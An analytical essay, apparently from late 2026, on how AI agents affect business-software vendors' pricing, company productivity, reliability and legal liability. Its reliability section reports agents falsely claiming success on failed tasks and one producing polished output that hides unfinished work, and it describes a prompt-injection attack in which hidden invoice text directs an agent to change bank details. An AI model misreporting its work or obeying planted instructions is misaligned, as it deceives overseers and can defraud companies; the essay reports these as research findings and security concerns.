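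The vendor can make up the loss by charging for what the agent does. If each worker used to answer 500 enquiries a month, the agent now answers 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. A fee of 20 cents per enquiry would bring in the missing $48,000.

But the vendor's profit would still be lower, because the agent costs more to run than a seat. One more employee using a program adds little to the vendor's costs. To answer one enquiry, an agent may call an AI model several times, search the customer's data and check its own answer, and the vendor pays for all of it. The table uses assumed vendor costs of 20 percent of the price for a seat and 10 cents in model fees and computing for each enquiry.

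| What happens | Vendor's revenue | Vendor's costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seats, no agent | $120,000 | $24,000 | $96,000 | 80% |
| 60 seats, another company's agent | $72,000 | $14,400 | $57,600 | 80% |
| 60 seats, vendor's agent included free | $72,000 | $38,400 | $33,600 | 47% |
| 60 seats, vendor's agent at 20 cents | $120,000 | $38,400 | $81,600 | 68% |
| 60 seats, vendor's agent at 30 cents | $144,000 | $38,400 | $105,600 | 73% |

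The vendor would have to charge 26 cents to earn the original $96,000. At Agentforce's launch price of $2, it would earn more than $500,000, and the employer might still save money if it no longer paid 40 salaries. So a vendor could earn much more from agents, provided that customers buy the vendor's own agent and competitors don't push the price down towards the cost of running it.

The table also shows that a vendor that bundled a free agent with its software would win customers but earn less than if it had left the work to another company's agent. It might still give the agent away to keep competitors out. Unlike a messaging program such as Teams, which is cheap to give away, an agent costs its vendor money every time a customer uses it.

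Microsoft has settled on charging for Copilot seats and billing extra when an agent does larger jobs. Nadella says the IT department usually pays for seats, so that everyone has an assistant, while other departments pay for usage out of their own budgets. The number of Copilot customers paying for usage grew by more than 75 percent between July and September 2026, though Microsoft gave no starting figure.

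On 1 December Microsoft turned on usage billing by default for Copilot Business, its version for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and a customer's reseller can set it to zero. At one cent a credit, the standard price when Microsoft introduced credits in 2025, the limit would allow charges of up to $40 per user per month, more than the price of a full-price Copilot seat. Small companies often leave default settings alone, so this may bring in more revenue than a sales campaign would.

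Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office customers to take up usage pricing more slowly than programmers did. A finance director can budget for 200 seats in advance, but can't easily predict how much work 200 people will give an agent in a given month. Usage revenue is also harder for the vendor to forecast, because customers can cut back at any time, not just at renewal. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* presents Salesforce as an example of how complicated the change can be. According to Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, BCG recommends charging for a mix of seats and usage, rather than only for results, for most valuable AI products.

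AI has begun to affect software companies' margins. Snowflake attributed part of the recent fall in its product margin to less profitable AI work. BCG advises software companies to accept margins of 50 to 60 percent on new AI products at first, and thinks that some products built on the most advanced models may never reach 80 percent. Microsoft's cloud margin has slipped to 66 percent, but Hood attributes the decline to the growth of Azure, the company's business of renting out computing power, so it is weak evidence of Copilot's effect on margins.

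Vendors can cut these costs by using cheaper models for easy tasks. Microsoft routes 90 percent of Copilot queries through a mode that picks a model for each task, and it reported that one of its own voice models had cut processor costs in Dynamics 365, its CRM and ERP software, by 89 percent. In the example, halving the cost per enquiry to 5 cents would add $12,000 a year to the vendor's profit. But competitors' costs fall too, and Liu notes that cheaper models may force vendors to lower their prices. In that case most of the saving would go to customers.

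### Other companies' agents

Established vendors have most reason to fear the arrangement in the second row of the table, in which another company supplies the agent. Customers can adopt it without replacing a system of record. A sales manager can ask Claude which deals might fall through this month. Claude sends a request to Salesforce, which checks what the manager is allowed to see and returns the records. Claude reads them, writes an answer and, if the manager agrees, updates the forecast in Salesforce. The company's authoritative data stays in Salesforce, but the manager may not open Salesforce all day.

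In August 2026 Salesforce announced "Claudeforce", a partnership with Anthropic that began with a plug-in for using Salesforce inside Claude, with 37 ready-made sales skills. On 2 December, having earlier linked its software to Microsoft's Copilot, it launched ChatGPTforce, a similar product for OpenAI's ChatGPT and its agents. Wheatley reported that Desiree Motamedi, who runs product marketing at Salesforce, argued that the permissions, workflows and controls customers have already set up "carry through" to the AI tool. Microsoft has similarly opened Dynamics 365 to agents, which are subject to the same permissions and audit trails as human users.

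Marc Benioff sees this as proof that AI companies need Salesforce. He said in August that agents' requests to its applications had grown sixfold, and that the most advanced models "depend on" CRM. He is probably right that AI companies need the records. But the extra requests bring in more money only if Salesforce charges for them, and Liu reports that it is still exploring how to charge for usage through ChatGPT. The head of one software company told Liu that AI companies are like firms that lay electric cables, while software companies make the light bulbs. The two groups have not yet settled how to divide what customers pay.

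An outside agent can limit a vendor's growth even if the customer stays. A customer that already has an assistant may not buy the vendor's own, or upgrade to a more expensive edition whose main attraction is AI. Unless the contract forbids it, employees who only look things up might share the answers an agent gives to one account holder, so the company needs fewer accounts. The Workday customers that The Information described may be doing some of this already.

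Such a change would hardly show up in attrition figures. Salesforce loses about 8 percent of its subscription revenue a year and adds about 17 percent, partly by selling more to existing customers. If outside agents cut those additions by a third, its growth would fall from 9 percent to about 3 percent, while its attrition stayed at 8 percent.

There is little sign of this in seat numbers so far. Paid Microsoft 365 seats for businesses grew by 5 percent, or about 22 million, in the year to September 2026, though most of the growth came from small companies and frontline workers. Benioff calls Salesforce's seats "durable". Upgrades and add-ons should weaken before seats do, and the evidence there is less favorable to vendors. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft sold fewer of its older standard plans and stand-alone products than it had hoped. Hood said this was because sales staff were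 still learning to sell the old plans alongside Copilot, E7 and usage billing, and she expected some improvement by the end of the year.

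## Why individual use has been slow to change company workflows

Buying AI does not by itself change how a company works. Employees with an AI assistant mostly report that it saves them time, as the NHS staff and British civil servants who tried Copilot did, but their employers seldom see much difference in sales, costs or output. "Almost every company's had this experience," Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter told Peck (2026) for *AI's anti-change agents*. This matters to software vendors because a company that works the same way with the same number of people needs roughly the same software.

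### Where the saved time goes

In a hypothetical company, five salespeople write contracts and two lawyers check them, each working 40 hours a week. A contract takes five hours to write and two to check, so the salespeople can write 40 a week and the lawyers can check 40. If an AI assistant halves the writing time, the salespeople can write 80 contracts a week, but the lawyers can still check only 40, so the company still finishes 40.

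| Situation | Hours to write one contract | Average hours to check one | Contracts salespeople can write | Contracts lawyers can check | Finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI halves writing time | 2.5 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| AI's drafts also need more checking | 2.5 | 2.5 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Lawyers check only unusual contracts | 2.5 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

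In the third row the company finishes fewer contracts than it did before it bought the assistant, even though every salesperson can truthfully report writing them twice as fast. In the fourth row it finishes twice as many with the same seven people, because the lawyers no longer check standard contracts, which make up half the total. That requires several changes that an employee with a chatbot can't make alone: defining a standard contract, persuading the lawyers (who will get the blame if one goes wrong), changing the approval steps in the company's software, and finding customers for 40 more contracts a week.

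Bloomberg ran into the same limit when its AI system proposed code changes faster than other teams could review them. Elliott told Peck that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to build.

In the second row, the five salespeople have 100 spare hours a week between them. The company could cut two jobs, which is what vendors that charge by the seat fear. But it's hard to cut a job when the spare time comes in twenty-minute pieces spread across five people and many tasks. Most people seem to fill the time with other work. In a Danish survey (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*), 85 percent of chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks in their job. Some of the other work exists only because of AI, such as reviewing its output or writing rules for its use. About 8 percent of users had taken on such tasks where the employer didn't promote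 chatbots, and about 17 percent where it did.

### Large gains on tasks, small gains for companies

Experiments provide strong evidence that generative AI can speed up particular tasks. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research up to September 2025. In controlled trials, where some people use AI and others do the same task without it, productivity rose by about 20 to 60 percent. In field experiments, which test AI on people doing their ordinary jobs, it rose by 15 to 30 percent. Natural experiments, which compare people whose access to AI differed for some outside reason, generally found smaller gains.

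The productivity gains shrink as the setting gets closer to normal working life. This is probably partly because more than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four measures: how much knowledge it takes, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much background it requires. By this standard, getting an unusual contract approved is more complex than drafting one from a template. They also found that traditional companies often changed little about how they were organised, even when individual workers became more productive.

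Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects of chatbots on pay and jobs across Denmark. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching, in which chatbots can save time on some tasks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes in both between people who took up chatbots and similar people who did not.

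By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average difference in earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an effect of more than 2 percent. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff at similar rates to others. Encouragement did affect use. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and offered training, 93 percent of workers had used one at work and 28 percent used one daily, compared with about 40 and 7 percent where employers did none of these things.

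These results are weaker evidence about output than about pay. A company might keep the whole gain as profit, and Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their data on companies' finances ended in 2022. A useful tool might also have only a small effect on pay. The British civil servants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, which is about 5 percent of an eight-hour day. If a third of that gain went to them, their pay would rise by 1.8 percent, which is too little for the Danish study to rule out. The data also end before AI agents became very useful in offices.

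Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, 89 percent of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The average gain in sales per employee was roughly 0.29 percent. The figure is imprecise because executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted, for example, every gain of less than 5 percent as 2.5 percent. An executive might also fail to notice an effect that small and answer "no impact".

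The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Their past forecasts of their own sales and staff numbers have been quite accurate, though they have far less experience forecasting AI's effects. If they are right, a vendor that charges per user would lose very little revenue. But 8 percent of the firms expected to lose more than 5 percent of their jobs, and in the British data large firms expected bigger cuts than small ones. The average cut British executives forecast also grew from 0.8 percent in early 2025 to 1.4 percent within a year.

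### Complementary investment and the J-curve

Defining a standard contract and retraining the lawyers are examples of complementary investment, the training, data work and process redesign needed before a company can benefit from a new technology. This investment takes staff time, but accountants rarely record the result as an asset. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission distorts productivity figures in a predictable way whenever a general-purpose technology arrives. Such a technology spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

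Suppose an insurer's 100 employees produce $20 million of services a year. In the first year, ten of them stop handling claims to redesign the claims process and train the others. Output falls to $18 million, so output per employee appears to drop by 10 percent. But the ten have built a better process, worth about $2 million if their time was as valuable as before, which the output figures leave out. The next year all 100 handle claims again, and the new process raises output to $22 million. Output per employee appears to jump by 22 percent, although it is only 10 percent higher than at the start and the company gave up $2 million of output to get there. On a graph, output per employee dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

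Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever growth in output they cannot explain by growth in capital and labour:

growth in output = capital's share of income × growth in capital + labour's share of income × growth in labour + productivity growth

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital and labour then account for 2 points of the growth, and productivity gets the remaining 1. If companies are also building assets that nobody measures, the result is wrong by roughly this much:

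measured productivity growth ≈ true productivity growth − i × growth in unmeasured investment + u × growth in unmeasured capital

In the early years, unmeasured investment grows fast as a share of output, but the capital it creates earns almost no income, so measured growth is too low. Later, the investment levels off while the capital keeps producing, so measured growth is too high. In the long run, the two errors cancel out.

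Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure, after adjusting for the hidden assets that went with computer hardware and software. The 2018 working version of the paper put the gap at the end of 2004 at 11.3 percent. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year in between, so official figures were still understating growth decades after companies began buying computers. The dip in measured productivity can evidently last a long time. The 2018 version also found that AI had a small but growing effect on measured productivity, though this was four years before ChatGPT.

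Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated companies' hidden assets from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat the difference as the value of unmeasured investment. That is reasonable over long periods, but share prices also rise because of market power or enthusiasm, and they can move sharply while sales hardly change, as in the 2026 software sell-off.

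The J-curve is also hard to test early on, because a technology that needs ten years of preparation and one that will never pay off produce the same disappointing figures at first. One useful check is whether companies are making the investments at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, described AI use in May 2026 as shallow at most firms and mostly limited to subscriptions. They also found little sign that the typical firm was buying more equipment, unlike in earlier waves of technology. They think the weak productivity figures probably reflect a delay before new revenue arrives. But a company that has only bought subscriptions may not be in the J-curve's early dip, because it hasn't started the work that causes it. Training and redesign might not appear in the survey's capital figures, though, and the Danish survey did find many employers paying for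 training.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found direct evidence of a J-curve in American factories. With the Census Bureau, they surveyed manufacturers about their AI use in 2017 and 2021 and combined the answers with nearly a decade of performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. Greater AI use was associated with lower productivity at first. A plant one standard deviation above the average in AI use, which makes it a fairly heavy user, was 1.33 percent less productive. A second method, designed to isolate cause and effect, estimated a loss of about 44 percent, but only for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and the researchers do not consider that figure typical.

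Faulty measurement does not explain most of these losses. Half-finished goods piled up, as unchecked contracts would in the second row of the table, and plants bought robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning well-organised management routines that had worked before. Businesses that got through the losses then grew faster. Firms with heavier AI use increased their workforce by 0.8 percent over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent.

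McElheran and colleagues studied the kinds of AI that factories used before ChatGPT, and they could not tell when the gains overtook the losses. Their later figures also leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better. The results for older plants are still relevant to business software, because the vendors' largest customers are often old companies with long-established routines.

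### Electricity in the factory

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with factory electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. When electricity came, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which were already paid for and still worked. The machines still had to stand within reach of the shaft. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in buildings designed for that purpose.

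Factories took decades to switch from steam to electric power. Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity made business more efficient, according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Steam engines then still provided around 80 percent of the power for driving machinery in American factories. Electric motors reached 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, according to Devine (1983).

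American manufacturers' output from the same labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for more than a quarter of a century, then by an average of 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the faster growth to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

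A company that adds an AI assistant to each step of its old process resembles a factory owner who switched to electricity but kept the old drive shafts. But some differences suggest that AI will change companies faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to give up buildings and machinery. A company that changes its contract process mainly has to change rules, jobs and software settings, and AI can help write the new software. Many workers also have AI already, so companies don't have to wait for equipment.

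Other differences between AI and electric motors could make companies slower to change their workflows. An electric motor turns a machine the same way every time, but somebody often has to check what an AI model produces, so a company can't always remove the slow step. Models also improve every few months. A process designed around the weaknesses of a 2025 model may be out of date by 2027, which gives companies a reason to put off the redesign.

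The comparison also benefits from hindsight, since historians study electricity because it eventually succeeded. David later defended comparing electrification with computerisation against sceptics who argued that the two had little in common. Even if he is right about computers, the history of electricity can explain why a useful technology might show no results for years, but it can't establish that AI is useful.

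### The claim that 95 percent of AI projects fail

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30 billion to $40 billion of investment in generative AI. They produced the report with NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Drawing on the report, Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that about 5 percent of companies' generative AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth, while the great majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. Many people cited the figure as proof that 95 percent of AI projects fail.

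"The GenAI Divide", a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, draws on a review of more than 300 public AI projects, interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all carried out between January and June 2025. Its 5 percent success figure covers only AI tools made for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60 percent had looked into such tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out that 80 percent had therefore never run a pilot, and that one in four of those that did had succeeded. General-purpose chatbots were in use at 40 percent of organisations.

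The standard for success was high and not entirely consistent. In one definition, Challapally and colleagues required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, as judged by users or executives. In another, they required use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and measured the financial return after six months. By the first definition, a project that broke even would count as a failure. They acknowledged that six months may be too short for complicated systems.

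The sample is also very small. Wiblin infers that the 5 percent came from the 52 interviews, which would mean it represents two or three organisations. If it was three, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent even if the 52 had been chosen at random, which they were not. Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, objected that the 95 percent appears in a single sentence with no explanation of how it was calculated, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Four people who also work on AI agents wrote the report, and they concluded that companies needed agents that learn and remember, naming NANDA as part of the solution.

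Challapally and colleagues found that chatbots mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. Wiblin doubts the distinction because a well-run company should be able to turn more productive staff into more sales or lower costs, just as a delivery firm would benefit from giving its driver a faster van. That is probably true in the long run, but if the warehouse loads parcels no faster than before, the driver will spend the saved time waiting, and the firm will not deliver more until it speeds up loading too.

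Some of the study's more modest findings are believable because they match better evidence, although it can't establish what share of AI projects fail. Few organisations had a specialised AI tool in regular use by mid-2025. When Challapally and colleagues asked what stopped pilots from growing, the top answer was unwillingness to adopt new tools. One buyer preferred to wait for an existing partner to add AI rather than "gamble on a startup", an advantage Microsoft and Salesforce have been relying on. Companies that saved money mostly did so by spending less on outside agencies and outsourced services, not by cutting their own staff. Such savings would leave most of a vendor's seats in place.

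### Late 2026

Models have improved a lot since then, but executives' complaints have changed much less. In November 2026, Peck described a private dinner where one human resources executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had gained. Others thought whole workflows might need to be redesigned. Fear of liability is also holding back some companies, especially banks.

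Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruitment firm, told Peck that boards were losing patience and that some companies were replacing 20 to 30 percent of their leadership teams because those leaders could not make the change to AI. His firm earns money when companies replace executives, so the figure may not be typical.

Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, wrote in a recent note that Peck quotes that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. His evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies, excluding the seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven.

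This rules out a large, general gain, but there could easily be a small one. If a company takes in $500,000 per worker, the 0.29 percent gain that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues is $1,450 per worker, which an ordinary change in prices or demand would hide. Slok also wrote that companies outside technology were pulling back from AI. That seems to conflict with the growing share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI, although those customers may not be typical.

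Anthropic, which has an interest in the opposite conclusion, gives a similar explanation for slow progress. In the filing for its public share offering, it names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth, according to Peck. Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a seller of AI would rather blame its customers' habits than its product. "Resistance" also makes the problem sound more emotional than it often is. The lawyers in the contract example have good reason to resist, since they would be blamed for mistakes in contracts they had not read, while the sales department got the credit for the extra sales.

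In the Census Bureau's data, firms that used AI more broadly reported better performance, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may be quicker to adopt new tools.

*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending records and staff numbers for more than 21,000 US firms, linked by Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over the next two years. The whole increase came from the heaviest users, the top third by AI spending per employee in the first three months, which spent only about $30 per employee a month at the start. Their headcount began to rise only 6 to 12 months after adoption, as one would expect if they first had to learn how to use AI and reorganise around it.

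The figures measure hiring, not productivity, and a company can hire because investors have given it money. Kharazian notes that adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital than other firms, so AI may explain only part of the hiring. His result also seems at odds with the link in the Census data between heavier AI use and job losses. Ramp's customers may be expanding into new work while more typical firms use AI to save money. Vendors that charge by the seat benefit when customers expand, because 10 percent more staff usually means more accounts to sell.

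## Reliability, security and legal responsibility

In the example of the salespeople and lawyers, output doubled only when the lawyers stopped reading standard contracts. A company that makes this change needs to know how often the AI gets those contracts wrong, and a short trial is not enough to find out. An agent that handles 99 percent of cases correctly has about a 90 percent chance of getting every case right in a ten-case demonstration. If the company gives it 20,000 customer enquiries a month, it will get about 200 wrong. Proving that an agent is very reliable takes far more testing. Even an agent that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 cases on average has about a 5 percent chance of handling 3,000 cases without a mistake.

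### Twenty steps in a row

Most business tasks also take several steps. An agent that issues a refund, for example, has to find the order and check the refund policy before it pays. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, uses this formula to show that an agent with a 95 percent success rate per step completes a 20-step task only about 36 percent of the time.

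| Each step succeeds | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed | All 20 succeed, with checks and one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 99.8% |

For the last column, suppose that a checker reviews each step before the agent continues, catches 90 percent of errors and never rejects correct work, and that the agent retries each rejected step once. A step then succeeds with probability p + 0.9 × (1 − p) × p, which raises a 95 percent success rate to 99.3 percent.

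The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that a mistake in one has no effect on the others. Agents often get worse as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, on long tasks, agents got 58 percent of steps right in the first third and 44 percent in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers more than 23,000 runs by ten models, found that success fell from 76 percent on short tasks to 60 percent on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than the formula predicts. Success then levelled off at about 50 percent on long and very long tasks, which the formula doesn't predict either. If an agent's mistakes are concentrated in a few difficult cases, more of its runs will be free of errors than pⁿ suggests.

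The formula also assumes that no mistake can be repaired. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in full. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents had seen evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves, but it suggests that a separate checker could catch many errors.

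Repeating a step can make it much more reliable when the step has one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had AI models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. It made no mistakes. By their formula, a model that is right 95 percent of the time becomes right 99.985 percent of the time when the winning answer must lead by three votes. Twenty steps would then all succeed 99.7 percent of the time, with an average of about 3.3 attempts per step.

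Voting helps much less if the model makes the same mistake each time. An agent that misunderstands the refund policy will probably misunderstand it in all three attempts. Some actions also can't be repeated safely. A company can have an agent draft a payment several times, but the money should be sent only once. Wang and colleagues note that when current software returns an agent to an earlier point in its work, the agent may repeat a payment.

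Companies don't expect clerks to be 99.9 percent reliable, but they have had a long time to build procedures around human error, such as requiring a second signature on large payments, and they know roughly which employees need watching. Agents are less predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times each on the same tasks. The newer models were much more accurate and better at estimating their own chance of success, but they often still solved a task on one run and failed it on the next, and some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

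### How fast capability changed

A more basic problem was that, until recently, agents couldn't do most of the work at all. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The median project had taken the freelancers 11.5 hours. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six.

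The best score was about 4 percent by February 2026. It had risen to 15.8 percent by mid-year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of the early increase came from better testing conditions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. But an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, scored only 4 percent even after the testers extended the time limit and added software, so most of the rise since then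 is probably due to better models.

The index is a poor guide to office work, though. Brand and Burnham point out that it leans towards multimedia projects, and that each project comes with all the information needed and requires no knowledge of a company's policies. They expect that if AI systems score highly, workers will delegate more tasks to them, but whole jobs will not disappear.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to what business software does, using simulated versions of 47 applications, including CRMs, calendars and accounting programs. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, reschedule the less important meeting and post a summary on Slack. It gets no credit for doing only part of this. In April 2026 no model scored above 10 percent. By November, according to Anthropic's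 figures, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent. Shepard and Salimans, who work for Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting applications, deliberately made easy tasks harder, so agents should do better on ordinary office work than these scores suggest. Even a small model scored 97 percent in April on a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions.

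Until the end of 2025, the simplest explanation for why agents hadn't taken over much business software, or the work done in it, was that they weren't good enough. That was reason enough for a company to turn down an agent in 2024, even without high switching costs or cautious lawyers. Given these scores, weak models explain much less of the slow uptake by late 2026, and obstacles inside companies explain more. But executives may still be relying on what they saw in a trial last winter, when the models failed more than nine in ten of these tasks. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for less than four weeks at the start of December, so surveys of AI use can't yet show what companies will do with it. For most everyday work, Anthropic recommends a different model, Opus 5.5, which scored 21.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

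Even a 50 percent success rate is far too low for an agent to work alone, unless the company can tell which half of the work is good. In April, agents' own reports were little help with this. Claude Opus 4.7 failed about 90 percent of the AutomationBench tasks and wrongly reported success in 72 percent of those failures, or about two-thirds of all tasks.

An AI checker can also let through a lot of bad work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI system, the system approved 17.9 percent of the projects done by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the humans approved 6.25 percent. At least 65 percent of the work the system approved was therefore not good enough, although it rejected most of the bad work. A checker that catches nearly nine in ten errors is valuable when most of the work is right, as in the table above, but not when most of it is wrong. In one project,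 GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was crude and unfinished.

### Confidential data and hidden instructions

Even if an agent never made accidental mistakes, a company might not give it access to its records. An agent that answers questions about staff has to read personnel files, and whatever it reads may go to the company that runs the model. Anthropic by default keeps customers' data from its Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Eligible customers can still arrange for it to keep nothing, and it is preparing a version of the monitoring that works on data stored in the customer's own systems. A law firm or hospital would have to settle how its data would be handled before it used the model for confidential work, whereas it may have approved its existing software vendor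 years ago.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that ordinary software mostly doesn't face. A fraudster could send an invoice with an instruction for AI systems to change the supplier's bank details, hidden in white text on a white background. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, and would be suspicious if she did. A language model receives both the company's instructions and the invoice's contents as text, and it can mistake the contents for instructions.

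Shepard and Salimans met the same problem when they wanted agents to obey company policies found in spreadsheets, because a policy that overrides the user's request looks like a planted instruction. They therefore named the policy documents in each task so that the agent knew to follow them. A company can do the same for documents it wrote itself, but not for letters and invoices from strangers. Companies usually protect themselves by limiting what the agent can do, for example by letting it read invoices but requiring a person to approve any change to bank details. These limits make the agent safer, but people then have to do some of the work it was supposed to remove.

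A company also has to be able to show afterwards what happened. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents given the same task several times tended to choose similar actions but in a different order, which makes it harder for auditors to check that they followed procedure. Logs can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues looked at 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had crashed the program, after which the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. People had previously reviewed these runs to identify which agent was to blame, and in 21 of 25 such cases they had picked a different agent from the one that crashed. A bank could not accept errors like these when explaining a missing payment to its regulator.

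### Who pays for a mistake

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their AI. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount later. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

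The chatbot dates from before ChatGPT and probably wasn't generative AI, but the reasoning applies equally to newer systems. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses the case to discuss whether South African companies might be responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. The sum in this case was trivial for an airline, but the greater danger is that a chatbot can repeat its mistake. An employee who misremembers a policy misleads a few customers before a colleague notices, while a chatbot might give the same wrong answer to 5,000 people. At about C$650 each, roughly what Moffatt had lost, the airline would owe C$3.25 million.

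A German court took a similar view in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the sources cited in the summaries did so. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June the Regional Court of Munich ruled that these were Google's own statements and held the company directly liable. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court also rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. A higher court could still reverse the decision. If it stands, a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may not protect a company in Germany from claims by people harmed by what its AI publishes.

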